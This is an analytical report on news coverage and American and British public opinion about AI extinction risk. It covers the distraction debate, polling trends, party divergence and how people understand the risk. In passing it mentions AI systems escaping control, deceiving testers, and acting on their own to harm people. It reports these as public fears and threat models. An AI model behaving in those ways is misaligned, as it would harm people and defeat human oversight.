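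Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. Even if the headlines had no effect on anything, chance would make three or four of the 69 look significant at the 5% level, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. The adjusted p-value for the fall was 0.051, which is far too close to the conventional limit of 0.05 to be a good reason for ignoring the fall.

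A better reason is that the fall did not happen again in June. The June experiment was larger, and participants rated every statement about present harms instead of one picked at random. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect was probably between −0.2 and +0.4. Concern may still have fallen slightly, but a fall as large as May's looks unlikely.

The ratings may also explain why the BMJ's reasoning failed. In June, participants thought existential risks less likely than present ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if they took extinction literally, though some may have rated its impact lower because they doubted it would happen. Whatever the reason, present harms would seem trivial beside extinction only to people who thought extinction would be much worse.

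Reading five headlines in one sitting is limited exposure, and a person who has followed warnings of extinction for years may have stopped caring about biased algorithms. Rating scales also let people report being very worried about every risk, whereas someone deciding which charity to support, or which question to ask a candidate, has to choose. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

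### Why newsrooms may differ from readers

News programmes have limited time, but people can worry about a new threat without worrying less about others. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compared attention with worry during the COVID-19 pandemic, using surveys from the United States, Italy and China and measures of how much attention Twitter and the news gave to various threats. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Extinction stories might therefore displace news coverage of present harms even though, as Hoes and Gilardi found, readers remain concerned about those harms.

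The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by academic ethicists who blame both technology leaders and the reporters who invite them to predict disaster. Over a long period, though, extinction stories cannot have displaced much coverage of present harms. Existential risk appeared in about 7% of the articles on AI harms that Allaham and colleagues collected. Even if the software missed some of these articles, and each one replaced an article on a present harm, coverage of present harms would have fallen by about a tenth.

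The two kinds of story also seem to increase together. In the months after ChatGPT's release, when warnings of extinction multiplied, Ryazanov and colleagues also found more sentences about abuses such as fraud. ChatGPT probably caused most of both increases, so this is weak evidence that one kind of story encourages the other. But if the two were competing for limited space, more warnings of extinction should have left less room for stories about abuses.

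Marcus's complaint is about a short burst of coverage, when the loss of attention to present harms could be much greater. Anderson Cooper's interview with Coxon used airtime that might otherwise have gone to a trial or a hurricane, in which case it took nothing from coverage of AI's present harms. A researcher could check whether that coverage fell by counting stories on AI fraud and discrimination in the weeks before and after Coxon resigned, and comparing outlets that covered him heavily with outlets that barely mentioned him.

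### What lawmakers did

Distraction would matter most among lawmakers, because a law they fail to pass can affect even people who never read the headlines. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that stories of catastrophe are already shaping policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about the risk of extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the warning, became chair of a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

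The warning evidently reached the head of the Commission. Bareis and colleagues assert in their introduction that it also changed the law, but they don't test this claim. Their own research was a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Between those dates, lawmakers added duties for developers of the most capable models, perhaps partly because of the warnings of 2023. They also kept the Act's rules on AI in hiring, lending and policing.

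Bareis and colleagues also cite California's SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests for advanced models and made large companies legally liable for catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised models, but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content.

It is harder to accept their claim that Peter Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the center of American policymaking. Thiel has called would-be regulators of AI the antichrist, and Andreessen's firm has given $50 million to a group that campaigns against state AI laws.

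Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction hypothesis as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second is that these effects, if they exist, distract from present harms.

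Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the extinction statement, still covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. They also doubt the second premise, since extra money could pay for work on both kinds of risk. They concede that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, regulators might insist that companies remove biased and toxic material from their training data, but this might do little to stop a powerful system from escaping control.

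Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause, so the authors are not neutral. Their examples are accurate, but nobody knows what Biden or Newsom would have done about present harms if the extinction statement had never appeared.

The clearest case of extinction warnings competing with present harms for attention is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation. That may have been a sensible division of labour, but it left less time at the summit for present harms.

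*Regulating AI* (2026) examines American state legislative committees on AI and finds that they mostly discussed particular uses, such as chatbots for public services, job matching and medical diagnosis, and covered the benefits in much more depth than the harms. If anything kept discrimination off their agendas, it was probably optimism about AI rather than warnings of extinction.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing AI hype, used to make the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results in 2025, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He did not think the warnings had drawn attention away from present harms in policymaking either. He said that since Biden's order, safety campaigners and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally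 unwilling to cooperate.

### How probable a catastrophe has to be

Price's objection to the Nature editorial would stand even if extinction talk did distract people. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and suggests the slogan "big bang, low bar". Emergency rooms apply this principle when they admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack would be much worse.

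Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The explosion killed seven people, but AI might kill eight billion, so Price takes a stricter standard from commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatened the species.

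A one-in-ten-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 800 lives among people now alive (8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁷). The comparison with aviation is loose, because airlines run that risk on each of millions of flights, and it is unclear what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI. This hardly affects Price's conclusion, because the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the probability of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%, which is 500,000 times his limit. If that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still exceed his limit and deserve attention.

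Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, since anyone can claim that a new technology has some tiny chance of ending the world. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". He answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny, and that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be sure the experts were wrong. Price helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his reasoning does not depend on who he is.

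He has a good answer to anyone who calls the warnings fearmongering, but it is less effective against the claim that the warnings do damage. A person could agree that extinction is probable enough to worry about and still object to the headlines if the coverage led a city to stop checking the software its police use. People can also use the principle to decide when a risk deserves some attention, but not how much it should get compared with harms that are certain.

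Price proposes that the same community work on both present harms and extinction risk. Brauner and Chan went further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 essay for Time, arguing that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. This is plausible for many measures. A regulator with the power and staff to inspect how a company tested its hiring software could also inspect how it tested a new model for deception. And if smaller harms could accumulate into a catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh argues, reducing those harms is a way to prevent it.

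### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics disagree about how companies gain from talk of extinction. Nature's editors thought it would weaken regulation, while The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* warned that it would bring in regulation that suits the largest firms. In 2023 Sam Altman suggested that the American government license companies to train AI models, and Emad Mostaque, who then ran a smaller company, Stability AI, called licences "kinda moat", a barrier that keeps competitors out. A company might want both light rules for itself and heavy ones for its rivals, but evidence that warnings lead to regulation cannot support the editors' claim that they weaken it.

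Other critics think the warnings work as advertising. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their products could end humanity are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes a more careful version of the argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that Coxon may be sincere and that the danger may be real, but argues that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public, and that investors may pay more for a technology that sounds powerful enough to destroy civilisation.

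Serazio's own research suggests otherwise, at least for customers. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, with products that help people run a book club or write a eulogy. Companies apparently do not use the threat of extinction to advertise AI. Investors may react differently from television viewers, but Serazio offers no evidence that they do.

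The companies' political spending is a better test, because it shows which laws they want. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other investors in AI set up Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says it aims to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, wants tighter rules, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Bores had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature, and he lost in June (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*).

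OpenAI's record gives the critics some support. Altman signed the extinction statement, and two years later the company's president was paying for a campaign against state regulation, though OpenAI says no outside political group represents its views. A company that warned in public only to look responsible might behave this way. Yet the campaign would have been unnecessary if the warnings had already weakened the case for regulation.

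Anthropic warns of extinction and supports the side that wants stricter laws. Sincere people would do the same, but so would a large company that expected the rules to burden smaller competitors more. Whether a law would have that effect depends on its details. SB 1047 was aimed at the largest models, so it would have done little to protect large companies from smaller competitors, and OpenAI opposed it.

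The companies' employees have often worked against their employers' apparent interests. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to American regulators that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from reporting safety risks. A company that profited from such warnings would have had little reason to suppress them. OpenAI employees also criticised Brockman's donation, and in July 2026 a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a super PAC opposed to his. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman had promised another $25 million but told staff in June that he had no plans to give it. He wrote that he felt terrible that the group had become a distraction for people at the company.

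By the autumn, ties to the AI industry looked like a handicap for candidates. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to close general election races. Most of the Republicans the super PACs backed lost in November (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors corporate election spending, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and AI systems that might take their jobs "and maybe kill us all". He listed extinction alongside present harms as another reason for voters to be angry.

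## How public concern has changed

Americans have become more negative about AI since 2021, but their worry about extinction has both risen and fallen. In an April 2023 poll by YouGov, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race. By the end of 2024, 36% were. The figure then rose, and by September 2026 liberals were far more worried than in 2023, while conservatives were not.

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by repeating a question in the same words. The statistics publisher Our World in Data points out that most surveys about AI record opinion only once. Two American survey series come close to repeating the same questions, YouGov's on extinction from AI and the Pew Research Center's on AI in general.

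### Two questions that pollsters repeated

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the "possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ...". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives the results for March and June 2025. The late 2024 and June 2025 polls each had about 1,100 respondents.

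| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% |

The ten-point fall between April 2023 and December 2024 is too large to be due to chance. The six-point rise in the spring of 2025 is less certain. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which is only slightly smaller than the rise.

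In February and March 2026, YouGov changed the question and asked 2,177 people about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. Anyone worried about AI should also have been worried under this wider wording, yet the figure was no higher than in June 2025. People may think of a danger more readily when a pollster names it. The 41% does not belong in the table because the question was different.

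According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals make up between 25% and 30% of American adults, so their change alone would raise the national figure by 5 or 6 points.

Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the full series of results up to June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

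| Year | More concerned, all adults | More excited, all adults | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the rise in national concern came between 2022 and 2023. The overall level has hardly changed since, but only because opposite changes among age groups cancelled out. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

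The wording of Pew's question has also varied slightly. In 2021, Pew introduced it with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). This can't explain the jump in concern, which came in 2023.

Pew's question does not mention extinction, so people who expect to lose their jobs to a chatbot and people who expect a superintelligence to kill them would both answer "more concerned than excited". YouGov's figure fell between 2023 and 2024 while Pew's stayed level, so the two polls are not measuring the same worry.

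### What pollsters found after September 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, the London firm Public First asked Americans whether they shared his fear. It surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity, including 17% who called it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one.

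Other outlets made the result sound more emotional. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a rating of risk as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported it as terror. A person can rate a risk as moderate without being terrified of it. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people that spring to choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared".

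CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow down but not stop.

The highest figure came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey conducted by phoning random numbers and released on 30 September. Asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, or 73% in all. But 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33% who worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. Coxon had warned about companies losing control of their systems, which is closer to the second worry.

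General opinion of AI remained poor in October. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, conducted from 9 to 13 October, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good (Political Wire, 2026, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*). On 16 November, Roser's review of the best American surveys still cited Quinnipiac's September figure on human survival.

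### How one public can give both 27% and 73%

The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, and about 27% said that extinction by AI was likely. Less than four months later, Quinnipiac reported 73%. These two figures alone don't show that the September news nearly tripled the number of people who thought extinction likely.

| Poll in 2026 | What a person had to answer to be counted | Share |
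|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Extinction by AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov, February–March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Public First for Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

These answers can all be true of the same people on the same day. Imagine a country of 100 adults:

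- 27 think AI will probably cause extinction.
- 36 put the probability at about 10%.
- 10 put it at about 1%, but still find that worrying.
- 27 are not concerned.

A pollster would count 27 people by asking whether extinction is likely, 63 by asking whether there is at least a moderate risk, and 73 by asking who is concerned. The 36 people who see at least a moderate risk but don't say extinction is likely are no more inconsistent than a homeowner who thinks a fire unlikely but buys insurance. They may also be typical, since the median respondent in AI Impacts' 2024 poll put the probability of extinction or something similar at 11%.

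Two polls from April 2023 show how much wording affects results, because they were too close together for opinion to change much. YouGov found 46% of Americans concerned. Eleven days later, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults, partly to test YouGov's findings, and asked how likely they thought extinction was. About 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The gap between those last two figures came only from the time period in the question.

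Any trend drawn from such figures therefore depends on which polls are compared. In an older YouGov poll, 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Compared with that figure, The Argument's 27% makes belief seem to have dropped by 17 points. Yet worry appears to have grown by 27 points if YouGov's 46% from April 2023 is compared with Quinnipiac's 73%.

YouGov and Quinnipiac both asked about concern, so their gap needs more explanation. YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race, whereas Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival. People can survive a threat, and "could potentially" makes it easier still to agree. The two pollsters also had very different numbers of undecided people, 13% for YouGov and about 2% for Quinnipiac. Leaving them out gives

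46 ÷ 87 ≈ 52.9% and 73 ÷ 98 ≈ 74.5%,

which narrows the gap from 27 points to about 22. The difference in wording, the change of method and three and a half years of events all contributed to the rest, in proportions that nobody can recover from these two polls.

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose from. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Polls about nuclear war show a similar effect. In the older YouGov poll, which asked about each danger separately, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of extinction, 55% picked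 nuclear war.

Some people agree with both worrying and hopeful statements about AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agree that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agree that it will have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both (69.5 + 51.7 − 100), so a headline based on either answer alone would mislead.

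Roser leaves out polls based on opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly biased. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so its figures of 43% and 46% may be somewhat wrong for the whole country. The trend is more reliable than any single figure if the panel's error has been about the same each time.

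### Whether concern followed the coverage

If coverage of extinction risk made people more worried, polls that repeat the same questions should show worry rising after the big bursts of coverage in spring 2023, September 2025 and September 2026.

The timing of the 14-point rise in concern that Pew measured supports several explanations equally. Pew ran its surveys in December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Between them came the call for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky's essay in Time, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction, so coverage of existential risk may have raised concern. But ChatGPT had come out only at the end of November 2022, so in the same months millions of people also used a capable chatbot for the first time and read about cheating in exams and threatened jobs.

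YouGov's series began in the middle of the burst of coverage. The first interviews took place 12 days after the call for a pause and five days after Yudkowsky's essay. Perhaps those warnings had temporarily pushed concern up to 46%, and it fell back as they faded from the news. Without a poll from before March 2023, nobody can tell how high concern was to begin with. Hinton's departure and the statement on extinction both came after the first poll, but concern was no higher by November.

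Media coverage of extinction risk does not explain the 2025 rise well. *AI 2027* appeared online between March and June, but the popular video based on it came out on 9 July, after YouGov had finished its interviews, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book followed in September. Over the same three months, the share of people who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and strong concern about dependence on technology, loss of creativity and less face-to-face contact also rose by five points each. There is no obvious reason why an article about extinction would make people worry about face-to-face contact. It seems more likely that people were becoming more negative about AI in general, and that their answers about extinction reflected this.

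The most useful evidence on the effect of the September 2026 coverage is a question that Quinnipiac asked before and after it. In April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share had risen to 55% by March 2026, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). In late September, after weeks in which the possible end of humanity had been a leading story, it was 53%. Opinion had soured before Coxon resigned, and his warning made no visible difference to the answers. The warning may still have made people more afraid of extinction, since someone who finds AI useful every day can also think it might eventually kill everyone.

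This is consistent with the experiments in which people raised their estimates after one article or video, because those participants read or watched what the researcher gave them. Most people in a national poll may have missed the warning, and others may have seen it alongside many stories about AI in business. A pollster could better measure the effect of coverage by interviewing the same people before and after a burst of it, and comparing those who followed it with those who did not.

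### Use, advances and jobs

Daily use of AI could have raised concern independently of media coverage. In the older YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Frequent users see what the systems can do, which may make superintelligence easier to imagine. They probably also read more about AI, so coverage could explain part of their concern.

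Yet the spread of AI tools is too slow to account for much. About 32% of Americans used them at least weekly in June 2025, and 37% did in the spring of 2026. If every new user had gone from 37% concerned to 63% concerned, the national figure would have risen by only

0.05 × 26 points = 1.3 points.

Users are more optimistic about AI in other respects. In June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected it to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one, while Americans as a whole were more likely to expect a negative effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed about 1,300 adults in the early spring and again in the summer, also found heavy users less negative than non-users. More use might therefore make people more worried about extinction and less worried about everything else, but opinion did not change that way between March and June 2025.

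Visible advances in AI are a more likely cause of the change in opinion. The share of Americans who think computers are more intelligent than people doubled between 2022 and early 2026, according to YouGov. Still, many people seem to expect little further progress. In the spring of 2026, 26% thought AI was already better than professionals at conducting scientific research, and only 28% thought it would be in ten years. For creating software, the figures were 34% and 37%. So although people have noticed that AI is capable, few appear to have become worried by projecting its progress forward, as Good and Bostrom did. Most people cannot judge a new proof or hacking tool for themselves, so they learn about such advances largely from the news. If advances have changed opinion, news coverage of them may therefore have contributed, though not coverage of extinction.

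Fear for jobs explains Pew's figures better than it explains YouGov's. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% to 71%, and among adults under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%. Adults under 30 are also the group whose general concern kept rising. This fits fear for jobs better than fear of extinction, since a shortage of entry-level jobs affects young people first, while warnings of extinction should frighten their parents just as much.

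Worry about extinction from AI did not follow the same trend as worry about jobs. The share of American workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while concern about human extinction rose over roughly the same period. Although Americans increasingly expect AI to take jobs, the share of workers worried about losing their own job or some of their hours has been almost flat, at 35% in July 2023, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in the spring of 2026.

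### Why liberals moved and conservatives did not

The split in YouGov's September figures is the strongest evidence against the idea that coverage alone drives belief. Over the same three years of headlines, concern rose by 19 points among liberals but did not rise among conservatives.

Differences in what conservatives and liberals read do not obviously explain the gap in concern between them. Allaham and colleagues found that, up to October 2024, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often in their articles on AI harms than left-leaning outlets did. If the amount of coverage determined how worried people were, conservatives should have become at least as worried as liberals. Right-leaning outlets may have changed their coverage since then.

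A simpler explanation is political. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that when leaders disagree about an issue, the people who follow the news most closely tend to adopt their own side's position. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about existential risk. Conservatives who read Coxon's posts could also read that the president thought such fears exaggerated, which liberals had no reason to find reassuring. Attitudes to regulation changed in the same way. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier pattern.

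The timing supports this, since the parties had begun to diverge months before Coxon resigned. In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A study that October by Clearer Thinking, a group that makes tools for better reasoning, found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. But in early 2026, when YouGov asked about a technology ending the human race, Democrats led Republicans by 46% to 37%, and in June they led on Pew's question by 56% to 49%.

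A flat line among conservatives does not prove that coverage had no effect on them, because two influences may have cancelled out. Suppose that everything both groups experienced, including coverage, moved each of them by *c* points, and that politics pushed liberals up by *p* points and conservatives down by the same amount. Then

*c* + *p* = 19 and *c* − *p* = −1,

so *c* = 9 and *p* = 10. On those assumptions, shared experience made everyone more worried, and conservatives would have become more worried too if politics had not held them back. But if politics affected only liberals, *c* is −1 and shared experience did nothing lasting. YouGov's figures fit both accounts equally well. Even in the first, the 9 points would have to cover new products and fears about jobs as well as warnings of extinction.

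The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in the Economist's poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious. A few days earlier, Public First asked about the destruction of humanity and found a gap of only ten points, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. The parties had nearly agreed on the pace of development before the September news. Around the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). So conservatives have not become more worried about extinction since 2023, but a large share of them were already worried, and most want AI to slow down.

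### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI, so American polls are a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed in 2025. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% in South Korea, where AI products and news about them are common. Pew extended the survey to 37 countries in 2026, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a mixture of concern and excitement, with pessimism about jobs and inequality. Like Pew's American series, these figures are about AI in daily life, not extinction.

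Two days after Coxon resigned, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". This differs from asking whether extinction is likely, since someone who put the probability at 5% might call it realistic but not likely. That same week, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that broader worries about AI were growing in Britain too.

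British opinion could help explain why American liberals and conservatives diverged. People in Britain saw many of the same warnings, often from staff at the same companies, but Trump does not lead either of their main parties. If concern about extinction has risen equally among left-wing and right-wing voters there since 2023, American party politics becomes a much more convincing explanation of why concern did not rise among conservatives in the United States.

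## What people understand the risk to be

Two people who tell YouGov they are very concerned about AI ending the human race may fear quite different things. One may picture robots that hate their makers, and the other a system that uses up the world's resources while carrying out a harmless instruction. Pollsters record how worried people are but seldom ask what they think would happen, or why. Someone who reports little concern may also fully understand Bostrom's argument and reject it.

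Measures of awareness do not establish what people understand the risk to be. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a survey of 300 Americans in which researchers judged awareness from answers to open questions. They called the method rough because some participants contradicted themselves or did not take the questions seriously. People's ratings of their own understanding do not establish it either. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey from August 2025, 55% of Americans said they understood the issues surrounding AI at least a fair amount. The share was 68% among men and 44% among women, but this gap may only reflect greater confidence among men.

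### Death, takeover and lost potential

Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes events that people survive but that permanently destroy humanity's potential. There is little sign that the public uses the idea this way.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1,391,195 tweets about AI, the earliest from 2018. Their software placed words that occur in similar contexts close together and identified clusters as topics. They labelled one of the Twitter topics "existential risk", and the five terms nearest its centre were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". None of these refers to permanence or to a machine's goals. Five terms are a very short summary, though, and the tweets came from verified accounts, many belonging to public figures and organisations.

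"Take over" can describe an outcome with survivors. Permanent rule by machines would meet Bostrom's definition, but a takeover that people later reversed, as they do in films, would not. Polls have not separated extinction from permanent disempowerment. Kestin and Soares's question to their Harvard audience covered both, so someone who expected only one could give the same answer as someone who expected only the other.

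In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people what they had in mind when they thought about extinction. Most assumed a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone. They were about evenly split on whether it would be sudden or gradual. The researchers had defined extinction as no humans ever living again, so the answers can't show whether people would consider a permanent tyranny a comparable disaster.

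For *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025), researchers gave engineering students Wikipedia's description of p(doom), the probability of "catastrophic outcomes" from AI. The 664 students who gave an estimate were sharply divided between low and high numbers. The definition is loose enough that some may have been estimating the chance of extinction and others the chance of mass unemployment, so part of the split may reflect different readings of the question.

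*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) criticises public debate for grouping together mass death, the collapse of states, extinction and permanent loss of control. It proposes considering separately whether people survive, whether civilisation keeps enough of its capacity, and whether humans still have meaningful control. Pollsters could easily turn these into three questions.

### A competent system with the wrong goal

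The best evidence on how people reason about the cause of the risk comes from Rethink Priorities. In an earlier survey, it found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. It then showed the statement to a new sample of 1,101 people and asked them to explain their answers in their own words. One researcher sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and could assign a comment to several. A second researcher checked the sorting.

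Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, often naming climate change. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. About 9% thought people would keep AI under control, and the same share mentioned its benefits. Five percent thought AI could not do such harm, typically because it would lack sentience or emotions. Only 3% brought up science fiction, and two people pointed out that AI has no physical body.

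Most of these comments show no sign of misunderstanding. Someone who thinks climate change is more urgent may know exactly what Bostrom meant. The themes that come closest to misreading his argument are control, incapacity and the lack of a body, which together account for at most 14% of the people who disagreed, or about 50 people. But a comment of one or two lines may not show how confused its writer is, and people do not always know the reasons for their beliefs.

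Some people who trusted that humans could control AI said that it can do only what its programmers tell it to do. This is reassuring only if the instructions are right, unlike those in Bostrom's example of an AI told to make people smile.

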